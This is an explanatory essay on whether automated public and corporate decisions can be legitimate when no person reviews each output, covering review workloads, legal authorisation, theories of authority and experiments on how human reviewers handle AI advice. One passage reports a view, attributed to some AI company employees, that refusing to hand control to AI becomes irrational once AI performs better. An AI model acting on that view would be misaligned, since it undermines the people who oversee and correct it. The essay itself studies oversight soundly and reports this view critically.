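# The Legitimacy of Automated Decisions When Humans Cannot Review Every Output

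## What the question is and why individual review runs out

Automated decision-making is the use of machines to make decisions that people used to make, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit or whether a post stays online. Governments and companies have done this for decades with software that follows hand-written rules. They now also use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data. In some fields there are now too many decisions for any realistic staff to review individually, which raises the question of what gives anyone the right to enforce a decision that no person has reviewed.

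### The terms

An automated decision is an outcome for a person or organisation that a machine produces and that takes effect without a person deciding it. For example, software might refuse a housing claim overnight, so that no payment goes out. Lord Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, uses the term more broadly to include digital aids that only guide a human decision. The narrower sense covers the harder cases, because an official who takes a machine's advice still makes a decision. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a system close to the boundary between automated and human decisions. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, it scores requests for advance payments with a machine-learning model and passes the riskiest to staff. The flag is automatic, but a refusal that follows is a human decision, provided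 the member of staff really makes it.

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision and have others treat it as binding. Philosophers disagree about where this right comes from, but it differs from accuracy and even-handedness. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan ask whether it is morally justifiable to automate a given kind of decision at all before they compare error rates between groups. Making facial analysis software equally accurate for everyone does not give a government the right to oppress people with it.

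Acceptance is the belief of those affected that the decision-maker has the right to decide. Surveys can measure it, and it can differ from legitimacy in both directions. A claimant who gets her money may never ask whether the agency had any authority to decide, while a claimant whom the agency rightly turns down may think the whole system is a fraud. Legality is narrower still. A decision is lawful if the law gives the decision-maker the power to make it and the decision stays within that power. If a statute reserves a decision to a named officer and a machine makes it instead, the decision is unlawful even if the claimant gets exactly the right amount.

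In individual review, a person examines a single output before it takes effect. Sign-off is formal approval, whether or not the person giving it examined anything. For example, a manager who approves 5,000 refusals with one click has signed off on them without reviewing any.

A verification process is the whole set of checks meant to show that a system's outputs meet a stated standard. An agency might have caseworkers redo 2,000 finished claims a month from the original papers and compare their results with the machine's. Inspectability is the ability of outsiders to examine such a process and repeat its checks. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database and also publish summary reports, so anyone can compare the two. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) made this comparison for the second half of 2025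 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. LinkedIn's reports counted 4.01 million actions that the company took on its own initiative to enforce its terms, while the database held 0.15 million. The comparison does not show which figure was right.

### The arithmetic of individual review

A hypothetical benefits agency decides 1,000,000 claims a year by machine and wrongly refuses 10,000 of them. All the figures about its staff are also invented.

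The agency's director wants a person to examine every claim before the decision takes effect. At ten minutes a claim, this would take 10,000,000 minutes, or 166,667 hours. If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, the agency needs about 104 reviewers. That is costly but feasible, and when an agency of this size calls individual review "impossible", it usually means that it would rather spend the money on something else.

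The scheme breaks down if the volume rises to 10,000,000 claims while the staff stays at 104. Full review would then take 1,666,667 hours, or about 1,042 people. The existing staff can either spend one minute on each claim or spend the full ten minutes on one claim in ten and let the rest through without review.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs in a period, L the reviewer time each one needs, and C the reviewer time available. Once V × L exceeds C, reviewers skip some outputs or spend less time on each, and the chance d that a reviewer catches a given error falls. If p is the share of outputs with an error, reviewers catch Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d).

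If a ten-minute examination catches 80% of wrongful refusals, the agency's reviewers catch 8,000 of the 10,000 errors in a million claims and miss 2,000. At ten million claims with the same error rate, there are 100,000 wrongful refusals. Reviewers examine a random tenth of the claims, so they see about 10,000 of the errors, catch about 8,000 and miss about 92,000 overall. Volume has risen tenfold, but missed errors have risen about 46-fold. A manager who tracks only the number of errors caught would not notice the problem, because that number is unchanged.

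The agency could keep up by hiring more reviewers, but only for a while. Naito assumes that the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring adds a fixed amount of capacity, and proves that the load then always overtakes capacity eventually. If the load grows at 30% a year and there is no further hiring, a one-off doubling of reviewers postpones the overrun by only ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Under the same conditions, permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones it by only 11.4 years.

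The result depends on growth that never stops, and Naito presents the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. If capacity can grow by at least the same percentage as the load, the load never exceeds it. Naito's argument is also about fields that anyone can flood with submissions, such as patents, where applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure. Benefit claims are limited by the number of people in a country who can claim. But an agency that moves from yearly to monthly reassessment has twelve times as many decisions to review, even with no new claimants.

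Individual review also uses up the staff time that the agency automated to save. A minister told Parliament in March 2025 that the DWP's automations had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours, according to Counsel. That is about 4.6 minutes a claim. A ten-minute review of each claim would have taken 7.4 million hours, more than twice the time saved. The comparison is rough, because the minister gave no period and "handled" may cover one clerical step in a claim that a person went on to decide. Still, it suggests why departments that automate to save time rarely plan to review every output.

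### How many decisions there really are

Nobody has a good count of automated decisions, and the best public figures measure different things. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). "High-impact" means the AI output is the principal basis for an outcome, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) explains. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of the 445. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report.

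These are counts of systems, and one system may produce ten decisions a year or ten million. The agencies also report the data themselves, and nearly 60% of the uses with a reported stage were pilots or not yet in operation. Brookings also found that agencies had left out some of the required information on risk management for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation, which may matter more for judging legitimacy than the number of systems.

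The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* is the closest thing to a census of decisions in one field, content moderation. In 2026, its live counter showed 3.8 billion moderation decisions over 180 days, 43% of them fully automated. That is about 1.6 billion automated decisions, or nine million a day. Reading them all at one minute each would take roughly 35,000 people working full-time for the half-year.

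Few people would want a human hearing over most of the decisions in the total. Kieran Maynard found that one service, Google Shopping, accounts for the large majority of the records, almost all of them product listings that it removed as out of scope. The true share of automated decisions could also be well above or below 43%, because platforms label their own decisions. Trujillo and colleagues report that TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their own transparency reports described extensive automated moderation. After any plausible correction, there would still be too many decisions for a staff to read.

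### Where a person can stand

A person can step in before each decision, oversee the system as a whole, or step in after a complaint. Lawyers often describe this choice in terms of a loop. Sales distinguishes a human "in the loop", who takes an active part in each decision, from a human "over the loop", who takes no part in individual cases, and from systems that leave the human out of the loop.

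At the benefits agency, a person who reviews each decision before it takes effect opens the claim, reads it and can change the result. This role requires more staff as the number of claims grows, and whether reviewers actually catch the machine's mistakes is an empirical question. A person who oversees the system chooses the rule, watches the error rate and can switch the machine off. That work need not grow with the number of claims. Redoing a sample of 2,000 claims a month at ten minutes each takes 4,000 hours a year, or two and a half employees, whether the agency decides one million claims or ten million. However, the person overseeing the system will never see most of the claimants' files.

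A person who reviews decisions only after a complaint sees individual files, but only those of people who object. Their number can still be very large. In the first two years of the DSA, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30% does not measure the error rate of moderation in general, because people choose which decisions to appeal. It also excludes people who were wronged but did not appeal. A claimant who mistakes a wrongful refusal for a correct one has no reason to complain, so the reviewer never sees the file.

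An agency can combine all three, for instance by sending unusual claims to a caseworker, sampling the rest and hearing appeals. But with 104 reviewers for ten million claims, it cannot base its authority on a person having properly examined each one.

### Deciding in the minister's name

Leaders of large organisations stopped reviewing every decision long before computers existed. In 1943 the owners of an English factory challenged a wartime order requisitioning it. The regulations gave the power to the Commissioners of Works, but a civil servant in the ministry had made the decision. The Court of Appeal upheld the order. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have "functions so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them" (quoted by the UK Supreme Court in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)*, 2020). Under this rule, called the Carltona principle after the company that lost,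 officials may use a minister's powers under the minister's authority, and the minister answers for what they do. The law treats the official's decision as "constitutionally the decision of the minister himself" rather than as ordinary delegation, according to a judgment cited in training material from Francis Taylor Building (2020), a set of barristers' chambers.

A decision could bind a factory owner even if the minister had never heard of the factory. It rested on a legal power, an official acting under authority, and a minister who had to answer to Parliament.

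*Adams* shows one limit of the principle. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland. The legislation allowed such an order where it appeared "to the Secretary of State" that a person was involved in terrorism, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered the case himself. The Supreme Court held that the wording required him to, and it quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. The workload argument did not help the government either, because the task was evidently manageable for a later Secretary of State, who had considered every such order personally from March 1974.

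British ministers still think the Court was wrong. In a written statement, the UK Parliament's *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), the government maintained that the grounds for the detention were sound and that the Secretary of State would have made the same decision, and it proposed to validate the orders retrospectively. If it is right about the grounds, a reviewer who compared the order with the evidence would have approved it, but the order was still unlawful because the wrong person had made it. Testing whether outputs are correct cannot detect that kind of fault.

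The law is unsettled on whether the Carltona principle applies to machines, and Sales warns against assuming that it does. For British benefits, Parliament addressed the point directly in section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, which allows a computer to make many of the Secretary of State's decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The officer need not have seen the claim.

Under Carltona, an official reads the file instead of the minister. The parallel with automation fails because automation removes the official too, and with her the last person who might have noticed that a case was odd. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an American home care assessment in which a form asked about foot problems. The assessor entered that the person had none, which was true because the person was an amputee. A caseworker reading the whole file could have seen that the answer was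 misleading, but software that receives only the form entry could not.

Overseers have long had to oversee decisions they could not redo themselves. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a history of how American law has controlled expert agencies, describes the main devices as clear lines of responsibility, written reasons on a record, and forced disclosure. These let judges and legislators hold an agency to account without repeating its scientific work, and a verification process would have to do roughly the same for a machine. But Caputo also writes that courts increasingly checked procedure instead of substance, and that the procedures accumulated until they were themselves hard to follow. Checks on the benefits agency could develop the same problem, and 10,000 people could still be wrongly without their money even though every form was complete.

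Anyone judging such an agency therefore faces three questions. What, if anything, justifies holding a claimant to a refusal that no person has read? Can a verification process that outsiders can inspect provide that justification, or must a person approve the particular case? And if the process can provide it, what makes the process legitimate, given that somebody chose the standard, somebody runs the checks, and the claimant may have had no say in either?

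## Choosing what a legitimate decision requires

An agency or a company can defend its right to decide on at least five grounds: the law gave it the power, its decisions turn out well, it can explain them, the people affected can take part, or those people accept its authority. In a well-run office with human staff, all five usually hold, so nobody has to choose between them, but an automated system can meet some without the others.

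An invented case shows the difference between them. A woman asks the benefits agency for a housing payment. Her savings are above the legal limit, so she has no right to the money, and the agency's software refuses her, as any caseworker would have. But the statute gives the decision to the agency's officers, no law lets software make it, and the only word in her letter is "refused". Does she, or anyone else, have to treat that refusal as binding?

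### Authorisation by law

The obvious complaint is that nobody gave the software this power. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes how German constitutional law strictly applies the requirement that decision-makers be authorized. The state may interfere with a person's freedom or property only where a statute explicitly allows it, and the official who does so must be appointed through a chain that runs back through the government and Parliament to the voters. The benefits agency's software has no such appointment. The state can make exceptions, for instance for a private body with special expertise, but it has to justify them.

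Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that a chain of appointments matters for reasons of equality, even to a claimant who would lose either way. People who live together cannot avoid restricting one another, but they can object when some people decide for others who have no comparable power in return. If every citizen has equal influence over who gets the power to decide and within what limits, the officer who refuses a claim is not the claimant's superior, because he is applying rules over which she had as much say as he did.

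The sociologist Max Weber is the usual reference for authority based on law, but he was explaining obedience more than justifying it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) summarises his view that people in modern states accept power that looks bound by rules and attached to an office. Stone and Mittelstadt quote his remark that the basis of every system of authority is "a belief". This helps explain why a claimant gives in when she sees an official letterhead, but it doesn't establish whether she ought to.

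American lawyers have a further reason to care about authorisation. On the standard view, legislatures give power to agencies because agencies have the expertise and can adapt quickly enough to handle problems too complicated for legislators. Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that an agency gives up the qualities that justified its power when it automates with software it does not understand. Their main example is Arkansas, which in 2016 replaced nurses' home assessments of disabled residents with a software company's algorithm. This was the system that found no foot problems in an amputee and cut his care. Other severely disabled people went for hours without food, a toilet or medicine. Officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. In court, the agency and its partners also admitted that they had missed errors the residents' side found,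 and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to find them.

If Calo and Citron are right, even a statute that lets an agency automate might not be enough to make its automated decisions legitimate. Their argument is strongest where the work needs judgement, as home care does, and weaker where it takes little expertise, such as comparing a claimant's savings with a fixed limit. They want agencies to keep using technology, but to choose tools that add to the agencies' expertise and flexibility.

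Judged by authorisation, then, the refusal is illegitimate even though it is correct. But a decision can have legal authority and still be terrible. A legislature could supply the missing authority with one clause, like the one in Britain's Social Security Act 1998, without making any refusal more accurate. The democratic link can also be very weak. As Engel points out, a voter cannot really verify whether she has any influence on who sits in Parliament. Her influence on any particular decision is even more indirect. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that no real democracy gives its citizens equal influence, and they treat legitimacy as a matter of degree. That seems right, but it means that poor claimants, who tend to have the least political influence, get less from authorisation than the theory promises.

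### Better results

A claimant may care more about whether the agency decides correctly. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz built a theory of authority on roughly this idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to his normal justification thesis, a person should treat a directive as binding if she would comply better with the reasons she already has by following it than by trying to work out what they require herself. For example, a patient with an infection has reason to take the right dose of the right drug, and she is more likely to do that by following a doctor's instructions than by guessing.

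*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) lists this as one of two conditions in Raz's theory. The other, the independence condition, requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself. This rules out having a computer choose people's spouses, even if the marriages would be happy. If both conditions hold, the directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons rather than being one more reason to weigh.

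Whether a claimant at the benefits agency should defer to the machine depends largely on how often its refusals are wrong. If its 10,000 wrongful refusals are among an assumed total of 200,000, one refusal in 20 is wrong. A refused claimant who would misjudge her own entitlement more often than that does better to defer. Many people probably would misjudge it more often, because benefit rules are complicated. A claimant who is a welfare adviser and knows the rules better than the software lacks this reason to defer, so the machine can have authority in Raz's sense over some claimants but not others.

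On this account, the woman with too much in savings has to accept her refusal, even without a statute or an explanation. Many of the 10,000 people whom the machine wrongly refuses also have to accept theirs, which is a less comfortable result. This is because an authority cannot improve on people's own judgement if they follow it only when they already agree with it. Those wrongly refused could still appeal, but they would have to treat the refusal as binding until they won.

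Stone and Mittelstadt object that being good at a decision does not entitle anyone to make it. Someone with an excellent investment record might manage a spendthrift friend's money far better than the friend does, but still has no right to take it over. Raz has a fair reply. People have good reason to run their own finances, even badly, so the example fails his independence condition, whereas nobody thinks that claimants should decide their own claims. A harder case for him is a hobbyist who copies the agency's software and sends equally accurate refusals to everyone in her town. Nobody has to take any notice of her letters, so accuracy is not what separates her from the agency. Raz could say that people do better by following whoever controls the payments, but then the hobbyist could acquire authority by breaking into the agency's bank account.

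Better AI does not remove this problem. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believed refusing to hand control to AI becomes irrational once AI demonstrably does better than people. It also quoted leaders at Meta and OpenAI who opposed any such handover. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report's account of his position, which Axios stood by, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination.

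Judging decisions by their results also requires a standard for the right result. If everyone knew for certain what the right decision was, that knowledge could justify enforcing it, but nobody can appeal to such knowledge when people don't know the right answer or aren't sure one exists. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes the democratic response, which is to provide a political justification instead by giving everyone affected a say in the rules. A savings limit leaves little doubt about the right decision, but a rule that claimants must make "reasonable efforts" to find work leaves a lot. A claim that the agency's machine applies the "reasonable efforts" rule with 99% accuracy means only that its decisions match somebody's reading of the rule 99% of the time.

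### Reasons that citizens can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, agrees that good results are not enough. He also asks what power is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. The last question matters because, according to his *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a community does not govern itself if the people exercising power lack the authority to do so. He adds a publicity requirement, under which any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether those in power are following proper procedures and have proper authority.

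Lazar illustrates this point with a town that uses a computer to pick 100 special litter constables at random, tells only the people it has picked, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a resident to pick up rubbish she did not drop. The town did choose this constable, but he has no way of showing it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constable authority and failed.

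The agency must be able to show, when asked, which rule the system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the data would have changed the result. It must also be able to trace the system's authorisation back to the voters. It does not have to explain the inner workings of its model or send an explanation with every decision. How much it must explain about individual cases depends on the stakes and on what is feasible. Lazar thinks an account of the whole system will often be enough.

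He discusses a situation much like the correct refusal. He thinks the person subject to the decision often has no valid complaint, because the decision was justified, but everyone else does, because the agency has used power that the public never gave it. The refusal is therefore illegitimate, but it mainly wrongs the public.

Lazar's own reasoning suggests that the claimant has a grievance too. He argues that proper procedure should protect people from the risk of a bad decision as well as from bad decisions themselves. The agency was right to refuse the woman, but she cannot tell from its one-word letter whether she is among the 190,000 people it rightly refused or the 10,000 it wrongly refused.

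Critics reply that explanations matter less than accuracy when the stakes are high. Many patients would choose the more effective of two drugs even if doctors understood only how the other one worked. Lazar answers that governments and platforms often lack the advantages of medicine, where trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Sometimes nobody can measure accuracy. If a judge keeps a defendant in custody because software predicts another arrest, no one will learn whether he would have been arrested again if released.

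The benefits agency falls between the clinic and the courtroom. Caseworkers can redo a savings calculation, so they can measure how often the machine gets it wrong. But the agency saves money on every refusal, right or wrong, which gives a claimant less reason to trust it than she has to trust her doctor. Under Lazar's answer, checking can therefore partly replace explanation, at least if people who do not share the agency's incentives can repeat the checks.

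### Taking part and understanding

An agency could meet the publicity requirement without letting claimants play any part in its decisions. Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that legitimate procedures must allow both participation and comprehension. By "algocracy" he means a system of government organised around algorithms, which limit how people can take part in public decisions and understand them. He models the danger on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. The argument for epistocracy is that good outcomes make decisions legitimate, so the group best at finding them should rule. Estlund resists that conclusion because rulers must be able to justify their procedures in terms that the ruled can follow. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts and argues that growing reliance on them threatens legitimacy by reducing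 the scope for participation and comprehension.

Danaher's example of how this can happen gradually, without people noticing, is an Amazon warehouse where software stores each product wherever there is free shelf space. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the software. He thinks citizens need more than a general rationale like this. Taxpayers, for example, must be able to examine and dispute the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that this is its purpose.

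The one-word refusal fails on both counts. However, Danaher thinks outcomes matter too, so a refusal's accuracy would count somewhat toward its legitimacy. He also concedes that algorithms may help governments collect more tax, and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, provided that programmers do not build in the same biases. He considers the loss of participation a real harm that should be weighed against those gains.

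A difficulty for his argument is that much ordinary administration would fail the same test. Long before machine learning, few claimants could have followed the guidance manual that their caseworker used. An agency might respond by adding hearings and consultations. But in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) warn that extra stages can favour those with the most resources and keep people from getting help in time. Their minimum conditions for a legitimate administration include transparency, fair treatment, and using public money effectively without being held up by procedure.

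There is also some evidence that people want participation mainly for what it gets them. In an experiment that Engel ran with two colleagues, participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it as tax, which would go to organisations on a list of ten. A random draw picked the recipient by default, but participants could pay to have a say. The more personal influence they could get, the more they paid for it, and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most also believed, correctly, that other people would choose recipients they themselves found acceptable, and the experimenters concluded that participants were paying to steer the money, not for participation itself. A claimant who asks for a hearing may likewise only want her money, but a laboratory game about donations is very different from a benefits office, and what people will pay for does not settle what an agency owes them.

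### Recognition by the governed

Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean acceptance, which he openly treats as a fact about an audience. He distinguishes it from alignment, which concerns whether an AI system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely. Even if a system were perfectly aligned, people could still ask who had the right to choose its objectives. He thinks this has already happened with social media. Platforms let far more people publish, but the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech.

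Two older bodies of work support this view. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people obey authorities largely because they regard them and their procedures as proper, and that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they get a hearing, neutral and respectful treatment, and an explanation they can follow. The political theorist David Beetham set out three tests for power: whether it follows established rules, whether people can justify those rules by shared beliefs, and whether those subject to it show their consent. Beetham asked whether power can be justified in terms of what people believe, and people can be wrong about that. He did not think a favourable opinion poll makes power legitimate.

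The correct refusal shows the difference. It fails Beetham's tests because the agency broke the established rule about who decides. If only belief matters, the refusal is legitimate as long as nobody finds out that the software had no legal basis and claimants accept one-word letters. It stops being legitimate when a newspaper reports the missing legal basis. Tyler's work suggests that claimants would not accept the letters for long, but that is a prediction about claimants, and the agency's conduct was the same before and after the newspaper report.

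Stone and Mittelstadt make a similar criticism of belief as a standard. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. A person who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is making a claim about the police, so a survey showing that most people approve would not refute her. Automated systems may be especially likely to get undeserved approval, because people stop questioning services they use every day and computers look objective.

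Abiri sees the danger too. He cites research in China which found that legal forms made even online censorship seem more legitimate, despite the absence of independent courts or guaranteed rights. He calls such forms thin legality, meaning public, stable rules that officials apply consistently. Thick legality also requires that a political community makes the rules, hears the reasons for them and can contest them. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on authorisation and reasons, so Abiri has to rely on grounds other than recognition to say which kind of recognition is worth having.

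### When the decider is a company

Suppose a bank's software correctly turns down a loan, and no statute mentions the software. The missing statute matters much less here, because a bank needs no special legal authority to refuse to lend its own money, as long as it obeys the laws on credit and discrimination. A customer who dislikes the software can also try another bank.

In private dealings, consent often makes decisions legitimate, as authorisation does for the state. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent can legitimise important automated decisions. Consent counts only if the customer knows what she is agreeing to and has a reasonable alternative. Many customers do not know that software is deciding, and if every lender uses it, they have nowhere else to go. People with little money have the fewest alternatives, so consent fails for them first. John Rawls's idea of public reason,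 which requires power to rest on principles that no reasonable person would reject, does not help much either. It may settle basic rights, but a designer cannot use it to decide how many false alarms to accept for each missed case.

Stone and Mittelstadt prefer the approach states already take to insurance. States license insurers, set capital requirements and ban discrimination, while the companies set the premiums. Legislators could authorise automated systems in the same way, without having to make technical decisions themselves.

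Some companies hold power that looks more like a government's. Laws in many countries protect platforms from liability for pirated material if they remove it promptly, so platforms remove too much. In Lazar's view, these platforms are rewriting copyright law without anyone's permission. Meta set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its moderation decisions. Abiri grants that such a body can improve how a company moderates speech, but it cannot show why the company should have that power.

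Private companies can also gain power over a public agency's decisions through procurement. If the benefits agency buys its model, the vendor's choices affect claimants who have never heard of it and cannot vote it out. Lazar argues that the head of the company behind COMPAS, a proprietary American tool for predicting reoffending, could influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the company's engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another.

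A buyer may not be able to undo such choices. In a 2025 experiment, Engel and his colleagues gave four language models moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then instructed them to follow a particular moral theory. Google's Gemini changed its answers readily, while Meta's Llama hardly changed its answers. Newer models may behave differently, but an agency could run the same test on any model before buying it.

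### Which grounds a verification process can supply

None of the five grounds is enough alone. The hobbyist's letters show this for accuracy, and a lawful agency that got half its decisions wrong would show it for authorisation. A reasonable standard for the benefits agency would require legal authority, a known and tolerable error rate, and reasons for each refusal that the claimant can obtain and dispute. Participation in setting the rules would strengthen the agency's position, and acceptance would make its work easier.

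A verification process can most directly provide evidence of good results. If caseworkers redo a sample of claims and find few mistakes, claimants have the kind of reason to defer that Raz sought. But redoing claims takes the standard of correctness as given, so it can't show whether the savings limit is too low or what "reasonable efforts" should mean.

If outsiders can inspect such a process, it can also supply many of the reasons Lazar wants, because it can document the rule, the evidence, and how consistent and robust the results are. It would also meet part of Calo and Citron's complaint, since an agency that can find its own system's errors has kept some of its expertise. But a particular woman will not learn from it why the system refused her unless the agency also records the grounds for each decision and sends her those for her own case.

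Acceptance is less certain. Good checks may persuade people that the agency deserves its power, but a publicity campaign may do the same, so people's trust does not show that the checks are sound. Citizens can participate by helping to write the standard, and claimants can participate by arguing their cases, but the checks themselves give neither group a say.

Authorisation has to come from the law. An auditor who traces the agency's powers may find that no law lets software refuse a claim. The agency would then need legislation or a human decision-maker, even if the software decided the next 2,000 files correctly.

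## Testing whether human sign-off changes the decisions

Suppose the benefits agency keeps its software but has an official approve every decision before it takes effect. If she approves whatever the software proposes, claimants get the same outcomes they would have got without her, even though the agency pays for her review. The paperwork shows that a person decided each claim whether or not she used her own judgment, so anyone judging the agency has to test what its reviewers actually do.

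### How review becomes a formality

People tend to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some people overlook signs of an error, while others defer because they think the machine's judgement is better than their own. The report also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

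Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites a study of radiologists in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

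Even an alert reviewer can do little under bad working conditions. An official with one minute for a ten-minute file can check little more than whether the form is complete. If she sees only the data the software used, she cannot notice what the software missed. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gives the example of an empty address field. The gap may lead an algorithm to the wrong conclusion when the person simply has a protected address.

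Reviewers may also lack the power to change anything. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Governments have made human review a standard safeguard. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills and official documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that human oversight works. When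 they did cite research on how people use algorithms, they usually expressed doubts.

Green concluded that people mostly cannot do the reviewing that human oversight policies require, and that the policies therefore do harm. A promise of human review makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without justifying it properly. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who signed off on the decision.

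Green wants governments to keep human oversight of algorithms. Under his proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency must first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and give evidence that the kind of human review it proposes works. The public must review and approve this justification before the agency can use the algorithm. A benefits agency, for example, would have to show that officials who check refusals catch the wrongful ones, rather than simply announce that officials will check every refusal.

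### What newer experiments found

Green wrote before chatbots were common in government offices, and later research is more mixed. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the benefits agency's situation. It tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 also saw suggested answers from a chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at between 53% and 100%. With the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, caseworkers got 76% right, 27 percentage points more than the control group.

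Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions that some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion, the control group got 38% right, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by about 18 percentage points. On the easiest questions it cut accuracy by about two-thirds, which means many caseworkers gave up answers they would have got right alone.

Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%. Caseworkers seem to have had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was, since the correlation between their estimates and its actual accuracy was 0.04. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between more and less accurate chatbots.

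These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, and the caseworkers said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. An official who could consult the file and the manual might do better.

Specialists doing a task closer to their own job were harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times. Of those switches, 38 replaced a right judgement with a wrong one and 29 corrected a mistake. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

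In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident that they had not, and seeing the results of the previous round did not correct this. A visible failure seemed to help briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects right after one, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern is real, reviewers at an agency whose software is right 99 times in 100 would probably miss many hidden errors, because they see long runs of correct decisions.

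*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes a much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found nearly the opposite problem. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a lending game, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

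The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and followed neither very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

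The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed who was chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. Reviewers therefore let the AI's discrimination through even though they often overruled it. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers clear guidelines on overriding and data on their own performance.

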